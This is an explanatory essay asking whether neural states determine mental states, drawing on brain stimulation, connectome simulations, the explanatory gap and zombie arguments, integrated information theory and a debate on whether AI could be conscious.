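In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. In 1968 David Armstrong extended this identity theory to thoughts and intentions, which he defined by the behaviour they tend to produce, much as Kim later defined pain. If Armstrong was right, neural states determine mental states because mental states are neural states.

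Much of the evidence comes from damaged or stimulated brains. In 2004 Angela Sirigu and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, could say when they had started to move, but not when they had first become aware of intending to. In 2009 Michel Desmurget, Sirigu and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. Some felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot. When the current was stronger, they believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs move, but the patients denied that they had moved.

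So changing neural activity can change intentions. A dualist who believes in laws linking brain and mind would expect the same results, so they don't prove that an intention is only neural activity, though identity theory explains them with fewer assumptions. The experiments also don't show that an intention is located at the electrode, since the current might not have this effect without the rest of a working brain.

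### When people invent their reasons

Another argument for the neural description is that people are often wrong about why they acted. Rolls (2021), in *Mind Causality*, describes patients whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Such a patient may say that she prefers one house because it has extras, when in fact her non-dominant hemisphere has seen a picture of the other house on fire. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation. The best-known burning-house experiment, by John Marshall and Peter Halligan in 1988, tested a woman with a different condition, in which damage to her right hemisphere made her ignore the left side of what she saw. She said that two drawings of a house were the same, although one had flames on its left side, but she usually chose to live in the one without flames.

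Rolls explains confabulation by arguing that the brain has several systems that can produce actions. One reasons in words, others respond to reward and punishment, and another runs habits. If an emotional system makes a choice, the reasoning system has poor access to it and may make up a reason. Rolls concludes that we can know the real cause of such a choice only by finding out which system made it and what that system computed.

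This is a good reason to distrust what people say about their motives, but a weaker reason to distrust mental explanations in general. The woman probably made her choice because she had registered the fire without being aware of it and wanted to avoid it, which is also a mental explanation. Rolls also accepts that people who reason their way to a decision can usually report the steps correctly, since the same system does the reasoning and the reporting. If the student thought about her question before she raised her hand, his argument gives us little reason to doubt her account.

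Rolls does not want to reduce the mind to neurons. He thinks that mental events differ in kind from neural ones and occur at the same time, so neither causes the other. For him a cause must pass Woodward's test, come before its effect and be at the same level. He illustrates this with a network that stores memories in the connections between its neurons. The number of memories it can hold is about

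p = kC / (a ln(1/a))

where C is the number of connections each neuron receives from the others, a is the proportion of neurons active in each memory, and k is between 0.2 and 0.3. With 12,000 connections and 2% of neurons active, the limit is about 36,000 memories. Beyond it, recall becomes very poor. Yet a programmer who simulates the network never includes this formula, and no neuron has to check whether the network is full. The limit follows from how the neurons affect one another.

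Rolls is right that the formula adds no extra influence. But it explains why networks with quite different memories fail at the same point, which a list of firing neurons would not make clear. The formula is still about neurons, though. It shows that we need a large-scale description of the brain, but we would need a further argument to show that this description must be mental.

### One rhythm from many circuits

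Even if an intention is a neural state, its neural basis may differ from one occasion to the next. The nerve cells that control a lobster's stomach show how much the neural basis of the same activity can vary. These cells fire in three groups, one after another, in a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five versions of two of the neurons, six versions of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. This gave 20,250,000 different circuits.

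They then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. Of the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) were within the normal range on all 15 features. These included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was a synapse between two of the follower cells, which was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could also produce very different rhythms, so the rhythm depended on the combination of neurons and synapses.

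A simulation can show which circuits would work, but not which of them lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the claim that real circuits vary so widely. To support the claim, Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same current in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Later models have also given results consistent with theirs. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), model circuits produced rhythms with very similar timing even though seven of their 15 settings varied across more than 94% of the allowed range. But such circuits may behave alike only in ordinary conditions. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a disturbance, such as an injected current,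 can reveal differences between circuits that had seemed identical.

Philosophers disagree about whether variation like this is multiple realization. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that the usual examples compare coarse descriptions of the mind with fine descriptions of the brain. If "hunger" can describe both a person and an octopus, but two brain states count as the same only when they match cell for cell, multiple realization is guaranteed. They noted that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain area in different people and even in different species, partly by what it does.

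Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two corkscrews count as different realizations if they pull corks by different mechanisms. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. By this test, many of the working lobster circuits are variations on one design, with the same three kinds of cell inhibiting one another. Circuits that lack a synapse that others depend on come closer to real multiple realization.

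Identity theory is therefore compatible with this evidence if it identifies an intention with a coarse neural pattern, such as the firing rates in Andersen's monkeys, and not with the exact state of every cell. The lobster findings don't help answer the separate question of whether people and octopuses could share one such pattern.

### A chip that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists only need more data by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that tracked every transistor while the chip started up three video games.

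First they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. Each of these performs some simple operation that happens to be needed there, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but they had no direct role in setting it. Other methods picked out the chip's clock signal and some real influences between its parts, along with some false ones. None of them revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out on stored numbers, as engineering students learn.

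The simulation, however, ran the games correctly using only the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor. So a complete lower-level description can predict what a system does without giving us an explanation. The missing explanation is about groups of transistors, which someone who knew what to look for could find in the wiring. The study is a warning about research methods and gives no reason to think that anything besides transistors is involved.

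### Worms and flies

Biologists have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the nematode *C. elegans* for nearly 40 years. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, call such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. Wedgwood and colleagues use the worm, which has only 302 neurons, as an example of how hard it is to derive the behaviour of even a simple nervous system.

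Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They activated neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. A model based on the wiring predicted the size of the responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the data helped, but agreement remained poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutants that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better.

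Models fitted to recordings do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) reproduces the activity of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

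Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions, or 84% if we leave out one large screen. In that screen, the researchers activated 106 types of cell in real flies to see which made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had this effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92. A prediction about certain taste neurons is better evidence. Earlier work had linked them to attraction, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and in experiments they did.

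Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further by putting a model of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body. A separate paper, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), describes the wiring, which includes the nerve cord that controls the legs. Without any training, the fly walked around obstacles to find sources of odour:

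| Simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron's partners shuffled | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

But a hand-written rule steers the fly, not the model's wiring. The rule compares the odour on the left and right and multiplies the difference by one number, which represents how attractive the mushroom body's output makes the odour. When Minnick and colleagues fixed this number at about its normal value in a simpler arena, the fly without a mushroom body reached every source, and the one with shuffled wiring reached 85% of them. For this task, the wiring mainly served to make that number large enough. The tests without a body or a steering rule are more informative. Of 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew,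 seven passed. Some of the others failed for understandable reasons. For example, one escape pathway worked only after the researchers added an electrical connection that the wiring diagram doesn't record.

Models with trained parts are harder to interpret. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a machine-learning model that links a fly's wiring to 96 leg muscles. When the virtual fly turned, neurons running down from its brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies. Such comparisons with real neurons are essential because lifelike movement alone proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to connect a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and the result walked realistically. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) raises similar doubts about popular videos of simulated fly brains playing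 video games. The model in one of them had learned a single music track and made little use of visual input.

Extending a proboscis is very different from having a thought. The closest these studies come to a thought is probably a case that Kyllmann and Keesey review. The wiring of two cell types suggested that they switch between two visual pathways for fly-sized objects, and that an aggressive state should influence the switch. Experiments showed that the flies' aggression did depend on this switch. So a neural description can explain some behaviour, including some that we would ordinarily attribute to mood, as long as it covers chemical signals, electrical connections and ongoing activity as well as wiring.

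### What a thought is about

Even with a perfect record of someone's brain, we might not be able to tell what she is thinking about. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth could have had an exact double there, if we ignore the fact that human bodies are mostly water. When they said "water", the person on Earth was talking about H₂O and the double was talking about XYZ.

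Tyler Burge made a similar argument about beliefs in 1979. In his example, a man wrongly believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis affects only joints. If he had lived the same life, with the same events in his body, among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, his belief would have been true, so it would have been a different belief. The difference comes from how other people use a word, not from anything in his brain.

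If Burge is right, the state of a person's brain does not fix all her thoughts, so a thought about water cannot simply be identical to a state inside her head. This does not support dualism, because her brain, surroundings and history together could still fix her thoughts, and all of these could be physical.

Jerry Fodor replied in 1987 that such outside differences don't affect what people do. He suggested calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" whenever a certain coin lies heads up. Turning the coin over changes a fact about every particle, but not how any of them behaves. Likewise, the doubles on Earth and Twin Earth reach for a glass with the same movements. Fodor concluded that psychology needs a narrow kind of content, which doubles share. Donald Davidson's sunburn example makes the same distinction easier to accept. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but an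 identical burn from a lamp hurts just as much.

Fodor is right about what happens at the moment of reaching, but the history still helps explain why the brain is in a state that produces this movement. Fred Dretske distinguished what triggers a movement now from what shaped the system so that the trigger has this effect. A thirsty person walks to the tap partly because taps gave her water in the past. Her neurons trigger the walk, but we have to mention water to explain why they are connected as they are, much as we have to mention wood to explain a termite's jaws.

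### Grouping brain states into mental ones

To find the neural basis of an intention, neuroscientists need to know which brain states to count as the same. Atmanspacher would use stable groups of states, like those in the epilepsy recordings, but only if the groups match mental states we have independent reason to recognize, such as being awake or asleep.

Suppose that an electrical recording shows four patterns of activity, a, b, c and d, where a is paired with b and c with d. At each step, a pattern has a 69% chance of continuing, a 30% chance of changing to the other pattern in its pair, and a 0.5% chance of changing to each of the remaining two. The difference between starting in a and starting in b fades in about one step, but the difference between starting in either of those and starting in c or d takes about 50 steps to fade. Because these times are so far apart, we should group a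 with b and c with d. The chance of leaving a group is 1% from either of its patterns, so if we know the current group, also knowing the exact pattern would not help us predict the next group.

This method gives "mental state" a definition that researchers can test. So far, its success with epilepsy shows only that it can tell seizures from normal activity, which is much easier than telling one intention from another. If Burge is right, no grouping of brain states alone could separate a thought about water from a thought about XYZ. The method also cannot replace the mental description, because it starts from a mental difference that researchers have chosen.

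Atmanspacher thinks this removes the conflict between mental and neural causes. In his view, a mental state causes later mental states, but it does not cause the neural states that determine it or the ones that determine its effects. This would block Kim's argument by denying his claim that one thought can bring about another only by bringing about neural activity. But it would also mean that the student's intention does not cause the later firing in her motor cortex. That seems hard to accept, since the placebo experiments are good evidence that expectations affect what neurons do afterwards.

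### Could she have kept her arm down?

The biologist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that nobody has free will. He says that proving him wrong would require finding a brain that produced behaviour independently of its biological past, including its genes, hormones, childhood and culture. He accepts that complex systems have emergent properties, but denies that these can change how the parts work. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise.

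The philosopher Christian List, who worked with Menzies on difference-making, defends free will in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). He says free will requires intentions, alternatives to choose from, and control over one's actions. He argues that all three are facts about the agent, not about her particles. Suppose that 100 micro-states could realize the student's state of wondering whether to speak. In 60 of them, the laws of physics lead to her arm going up, and in the other 40 it stays down. Her psychological state therefore has two possible futures, even though each micro-state has only one.

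Sapolsky could answer that she is in just one of the 100 micro-states, so only one thing can happen. The weather also has several possible futures in List's sense, and nobody thinks that it chooses. List replies that we should judge what an agent can do at the level where agents appear, because psychology can't do without choices between options. This is a reasonable account of what people usually mean by "she could have kept her arm down", but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that free will requires two possible futures for the complete physical state.

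The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell does think that more than one future is physically possible. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that randomness at the smallest scales allows an organism's own organization to settle what it does. Evolution and learning have arranged its neurons so that their signals carry meaning, and the organism acts on that meaning. His point about evolution and learning is a good one and resembles Dretske's. His appeal to randomness is weaker and faces the same objection as Ellis's appeal to context, because Mitchell would have to show that an organism's organization changes the probabilities given by physics.

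Sapolsky and Mitchell largely agree that a person's past has shaped her brain. Mitchell thinks this is how she came to have reasons of her own, while Sapolsky thinks it shows that she never chose them. Recording more neurons would not settle this, because they disagree about what control requires. Sapolsky can accept that the student's arm went up because she intended to raise it, and still ask where that intention came from.

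## Can neural states alone explain conscious experience?

We can describe an intention largely by what it does. The student's intention is roughly the state that makes her arm go up unless something prevents it, so a neuroscientist who found that state would have little left to look for. Experiences such as pain are different. If the student bangs her elbow on the desk, nerve signals can explain why she winces, rubs the elbow and says "ouch", but they don't seem to explain why it hurts.

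This is why experience is the main candidate for strong emergence, as Kim recognized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conscious mind first among disputed cases, ahead of quantum entanglement, quantum chemistry and spacetime. In 2006 the philosopher David Chalmers called consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence, meaning that nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, even in principle. Whether experience also has causal powers of its own is a separate question.

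### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, starts from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke about two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Kripke held that if "heat is the motion of molecules" or "pain is the firing of C-fibres" is true, it could not have been false, because nothing could have failed to be itself. Yet we seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres. We can explain away the heat case by saying that we are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

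Levine thinks this goes too far, since what we can imagine may only reflect what we understand. He draws a more modest conclusion:

1. Before physicists knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever plays a certain causal role, such as making mercury expand.
2. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules play that role, which leaves nothing about heat to explain.
3. Pain has a causal role too. It warns us of damage and makes us avoid the source, and C-fibres can explain how.
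4. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing we know about C-fibres explains why their firing feels like that.

Levine calls this an explanatory gap. The gap doesn't show that materialism is false, because pain could be the firing of C-fibres even if nobody can see why.

One might reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, so they accept it as a basic fact. Levine answers that it would be odd for a basic fact to appear only in something as organized as a brain. But strong emergentists believe exactly this, so calling it odd does not refute them. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine's later work has moved towards their view.

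The gap also makes it hard to tell which physical state an experience is. Levine imagines aliens who act as if they feel pain but have a hydraulic nervous system with "D-valves" in place of C-fibres. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or the broader state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Our own experience fits both. So someone who is sure that pain is physical still doesn't know how broad a physical state to identify it with.

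### Beings without experience

Chalmers developed a stronger argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagines a "zombie", an exact physical copy of a person in a world with the same physical laws. The student's zombie twin would wince and say "ouch" just as she does, but would feel nothing. The argument runs:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no experience.
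2. If we can conceive of such a world without any hidden contradiction, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee the facts about experience.
4. Experience is therefore something over and above the physical.

Chalmers doesn't believe zombies exist. He thinks laws of nature link brains to experiences, so in our world an exact copy of the student would feel pain too. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* notes that Chalmers and Frank Jackson infer a form of dualism from the gap, while Levine and Colin McGinn do not.

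Most of the dispute is about the second step. People could once conceive of water that was not H₂O, although there could be no such thing. Chalmers replies that they were conceiving of something possible, a different liquid that looks like water, and describing it wrongly. We can't redescribe the zombie in this way because, as Kripke argued, anything that felt like pain to it would be pain.

Some physicalists answer that an identity needs no further explanation. Astronomers can explain how they discovered that the morning star is the evening star, and why people used to think they were two objects. But once we know that both are Venus, it makes no sense to ask why Venus is Venus. On this view, the same is true of pain and some neural state. Levine concedes that a materialist can "just stand pat and say that". But it still bothers him that the question of why the identity holds seems to have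 an answer for heat and none for pain.

Others argue that the gap lies in our concepts. *The Explanatory Gap* (Levine, 2009) outlines this strategy. The student can think about her pain by feeling or remembering it, or she can think about the same state in the terms of neuroscience. Neither way of thinking contains the other, so she can imagine the feeling without the neural state, or the neural state without the feeling, even if they are the same state.

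Chalmers objects that her zombie twin raises a problem for this account. If physical facts explain why we have these special concepts, the zombie has them too. It then wrongly insists that it has experiences, so the concepts cannot explain how we come to be right about ours. If the zombie lacks the concepts, physical facts don't explain why we have them. A physicalist can reply that zombies are impossible, but this assumes physicalism. Even so, the argument about concepts shows that we would probably be able to imagine zombies even if physicalism were true, so our ability to imagine them is weak evidence against it.

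### What can a pain do?

Suppose the student's pain is distinct from everything physical, and every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The exclusion argument is then a stronger case against her pain having physical effects than it was against her intention having them, because anyone who thinks zombies are possible must accept that she would still have winced without the pain.

If pain plays no part in producing a person's reports of it, she would have said "my elbow hurts" even without the pain, and Chalmers's zombie twin would have written the same book about consciousness. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that pain is nonphysical and changes what some neurons do, but then the physical world isn't causally closed. The other is to say that pain is itself physical, so it can have effects as other physical states do.

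| Position | Is experience physical? | Is physics closed? | Does experience affect behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | No | Yes | No |
| Strong emergentism | No | No | Yes |
| Identity theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russellian monism | It belongs to the inner nature of physical things | Yes | Yes, according to its supporters |

Epiphenomenalists accept that experience has no effects. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which doesn't help drive the engine. William James objected that if feelings had no effects, natural selection could not favour them, and it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food tastes good. In 1982 Jackson replied that evolution also produces useless by-products, such as the weight of a polar bear's coat. The coat has to be thick to be warm, which makes it heavy, but the weight doesn't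 help the bear.

That explains how useless feelings could exist, but not why they suit their causes so well. Jackson later gave up the view, partly because he came to think that a person's knowledge of her experiences must be caused by them. An epiphenomenalist can say that the student knows her pain directly, by having it, but it would still be luck that her words about it were true. Woodward's revised test doesn't help here, since it would count the pain as a cause of the words even if the neurons alone produced them.

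Strong emergentists hold that experiences have physical effects, and they reject the causal closure of physics. Timothy O'Connor's entry in the encyclopedia traces the general idea to Aristotle, who thought that human mental powers depend on a particular arrangement of the elements and yet act on non-mental things. O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong defended a modern version in 2005. On their account, a nervous system that reaches a certain complexity causes a new basic property to appear, and that property then helps determine what happens next, including in the neurons. This would make the student's report an effect of her pain, but it also requires exceptions to particle physics that no experiment has found.

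Identity theorists have the simplest account of how pain acts. If pain is a neural event, it causes the wince and the report because that event does. But they must accept an identity that nobody finds as intelligible as the one between heat and molecular motion. This seems a less serious problem than those the alternatives face. An unexplained identity conflicts with no evidence, whereas rejecting causal closure means rejecting a very well-supported generalization, and epiphenomenalism makes it an accident that our reports about experience match it. Identity theorists still have to answer Levine's question about which neural state a given experience is identical to.

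Russellian monists build on Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes matter only by its structure and effects. Physics describes an electron's charge, for example, as a tendency to attract some things and repel others, but it doesn't describe what has this tendency. Russellian monists suggest that experience, or some simpler ingredient of experience, has it. Every physical event could then have a sufficient physical cause and experience could still act, because experience would be the intrinsic nature of the things that physics describes.

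Their main difficulty is explaining how the inner natures of countless particles combine into one pain in an elbow, which looks at least as hard as closing the original gap. It is also unclear whether the feeling itself would affect behavior. If electrons could have had the same charge with a different inner nature, the student would have behaved the same way whatever they felt, even if they felt nothing.

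### The scale with the most power over itself

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, offers an answer to Levine's question about which physical state to choose. Its supporters start with features they consider true of every experience, such as being unified and having definite limits, and look for physical systems with matching features. Unlike Russellian monists, they think nothing lies behind the powers of physical things. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) write that these powers don't need basic properties like mass or charge underneath them, because "there is just cause-effect power".

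To find out which parts of a system are conscious, an investigator would do the following:

1. List the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, each with two states, and the probability of every next state.
2. Take a group of these units in its current state, and find the past and future states of the group that this state picks out most strongly.
3. Cut the connections within the group in each permitted way, and find the cut that does the least damage. The information lost there, on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller, is the group's integrated information, φₛ.
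4. Compare this score with the score of every overlapping group. The winner is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious.

In a three-unit example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a pair of units scores 0.17. This is higher than the score for one member of the pair alone (0.06) or for all three units together (0.13), so the pair is the complex.

The investigator must also compare scales. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists candidates from brain regions through neurons to quarks, and from minutes to microseconds, and the theory selects the scale with the highest φₛ. In work first circulated in 2024, Marshall and colleagues explain how to make the comparison. Their simplest example has two units, A and B, both off. Each has a 95% chance of being on at the next step if both are on now, 6% if only its neighbour is on, and 5% otherwise. Each unit alone has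 a φₛ of zero, and the two together have a φₛ of 0.005.

Now treat A and B as one macro-unit, which is on only when both of them are. If it is on, it stays on with a probability of 0.95², or about 90%. If it is off, it stays off 99.7% of the time. Suppose we set it on and off equally often:

- It would be off at the next step 54.7% of the time. Starting from off raises this to 99.7%, which is 1.82 times as likely, and log₂ 1.82 is about 0.865.
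- **Effect side:** off leads to off with probability 0.997, and 0.997 × 0.865 = 0.863.
- **Cause side:** if it is off now, the chance that it was off before is 0.911, and 0.911 × 0.865 = 0.788.

The smaller number is the score, so the macro-unit has a φₛ of 0.788, far more than the 0.005 of A and B as a pair. If these two units were all that existed, any experience would belong to the macro-unit. Two larger examples give similar results:

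| Number of small units | Highest score without grouping | Score of a grouped version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 1.118 |

A group of units can serve as a macro-unit only if it has a higher φₛ than any smaller system within it. In another example, each of four units has a φₛ of 0.024 alone. Two of them score zero as a pair if they are unconnected and 0.005 if they are very weakly connected. Both scores are too low for the pair to form a macro-unit, but a strong connection raises the score enough. Earlier versions of the theory did not apply this rule directly to macro-units. Without it, an investigator could build a highly integrated whole out of parts that hardly affect each other.

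The comparison between scales is open to Aaronson's objection to effective information, because the two scores again come from different experiments. One experiment turns A and B on together half the time, the other only a quarter of the time. Marshall and colleagues accept this difference because they hold that a macro-unit has no internal structure relative to the system it belongs to. That defence makes sense only to someone who already accepts IIT. The scores show where experience would be if IIT were true, but they give no separate reason to believe the theory.

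Which scale scores highest also depends on the formula. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds another factor to the measure and applies it to a pair of units much like A and B. With this factor, the macro-unit scores higher than the pair only at some levels of randomness.

Even if the grouped description scores higher, the small units still behave exactly according to their own probabilities. IIT therefore needs no gap in physics, and Marshall and colleagues say that it is not an emergentist theory. They suppose, for illustration, that the brain's highest-scoring description uses minicolumns, small columns of neurons, as its units, with a time step of about 30 milliseconds. Under IIT, a change in the timing of some impulses would then leave experience the same, however much it affected the rest of the brain, unless it switched a minicolumn from one of its two states to the other. IIT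 also implies that a nation is not conscious, because its citizens' brains have higher scores than the nation does.

Nobody can carry out this procedure on a brain. Two units can form a macro-unit in 14 ways, four units in 65,534, and eight in about 10⁷⁷, even for a single time step. Marshall and colleagues say their principles can at most guide researchers towards likely candidates.

### Testing the theory on brains

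IIT's supporters have also made a testable prediction about where in the brain experience arises. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared IIT with a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed. According to this theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. In this account, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central part. IIT's supporters expect the most integrated network to be towards the back.

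Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Brain scanners measured blood oxygen in 120 of them and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

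| | IIT prediction | Workspace prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | At the back; adding the front doesn't help | At the front too | Faces and objects differed in both places, but the direction a face pointed was clear only at the back. Adding the front didn't help. |
| How does it last? | Activity at the back continues as long as the image | Bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of 655 at the front showed both bursts as predicted. |
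| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Synchrony at the back was brief. The agreed measure didn't support the workspace prediction, though a later exploratory one did. |

Both theories had some success, but *Beyond Cortical Signatures* is right that the results also challenge both. The lack of lasting synchrony is the most direct problem for IIT, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it should have appeared. The missing second burst is harder for workspace theorists to dismiss, because a person's experience plainly changes when an image vanishes, and the same method detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain.

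The experiment did not test the mathematics of either theory. Nobody calculated φₛ for a brain or compared one scale with another, so IIT's supporters could revise the predicted location of consciousness and keep the rest of the theory. Participants saw every image clearly, so the results concern differences between experiences, not the difference between having an experience and having none. The researchers also had no recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice. But even if one theory succeeded completely, we would know which brain activity goes with experience and still not know why any does, which was Levine's question.

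### Same behaviour, different experience

IIT is also hard to test because it allows two systems to behave identically but differ in experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes simple systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and even go through the same overall sequence of states, but have different amounts of integrated information. Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised this as an objection in 2019. A network with loops can have a high φₛ, but engineers can in principle build a network without loops that responds in the same way and has no φₛ. If someone replaced the student's brain with a network without loops, she would still say that her elbow hurt, so no experiment that relies on what people say could show that loops matter.

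Supporters of IIT reply that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, whereas the substitute would have no experience to check. Each person can do this in their own case, but an experimenter has only the reports. IIT avoids epiphenomenalism in name because it treats experience as a kind of causal power, but it has much the same difficulty explaining how anyone's words could be evidence of experience.

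The choice of causal scale also matters in the dispute over whether computers could be conscious. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi argued that AI on today's kind of digital hardware is very unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees that present systems probably aren't, but objects that the article gives no real evidence that what a brain does is inseparable from what it is made of. He thinks the brain's functions may matter more than its material, even if they are not the kind of computations a digital chip performs. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, adds that engineers might one day reproduce any biological function that turned out to be essential. If the right computations are enough for consciousness, the relevant scale is the software, and the same program would be conscious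 on any machine. For Tononi, it is whichever scale of the hardware has the most power over itself. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a simple computer that perfectly simulated another small system, and found that the computer did not share that system's experience, whatever the system's function. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small causal parts, whatever program it ran, but accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious. So if IIT is right, making an ordinary computer conscious would require rebuilding its chip rather than rewriting its program.
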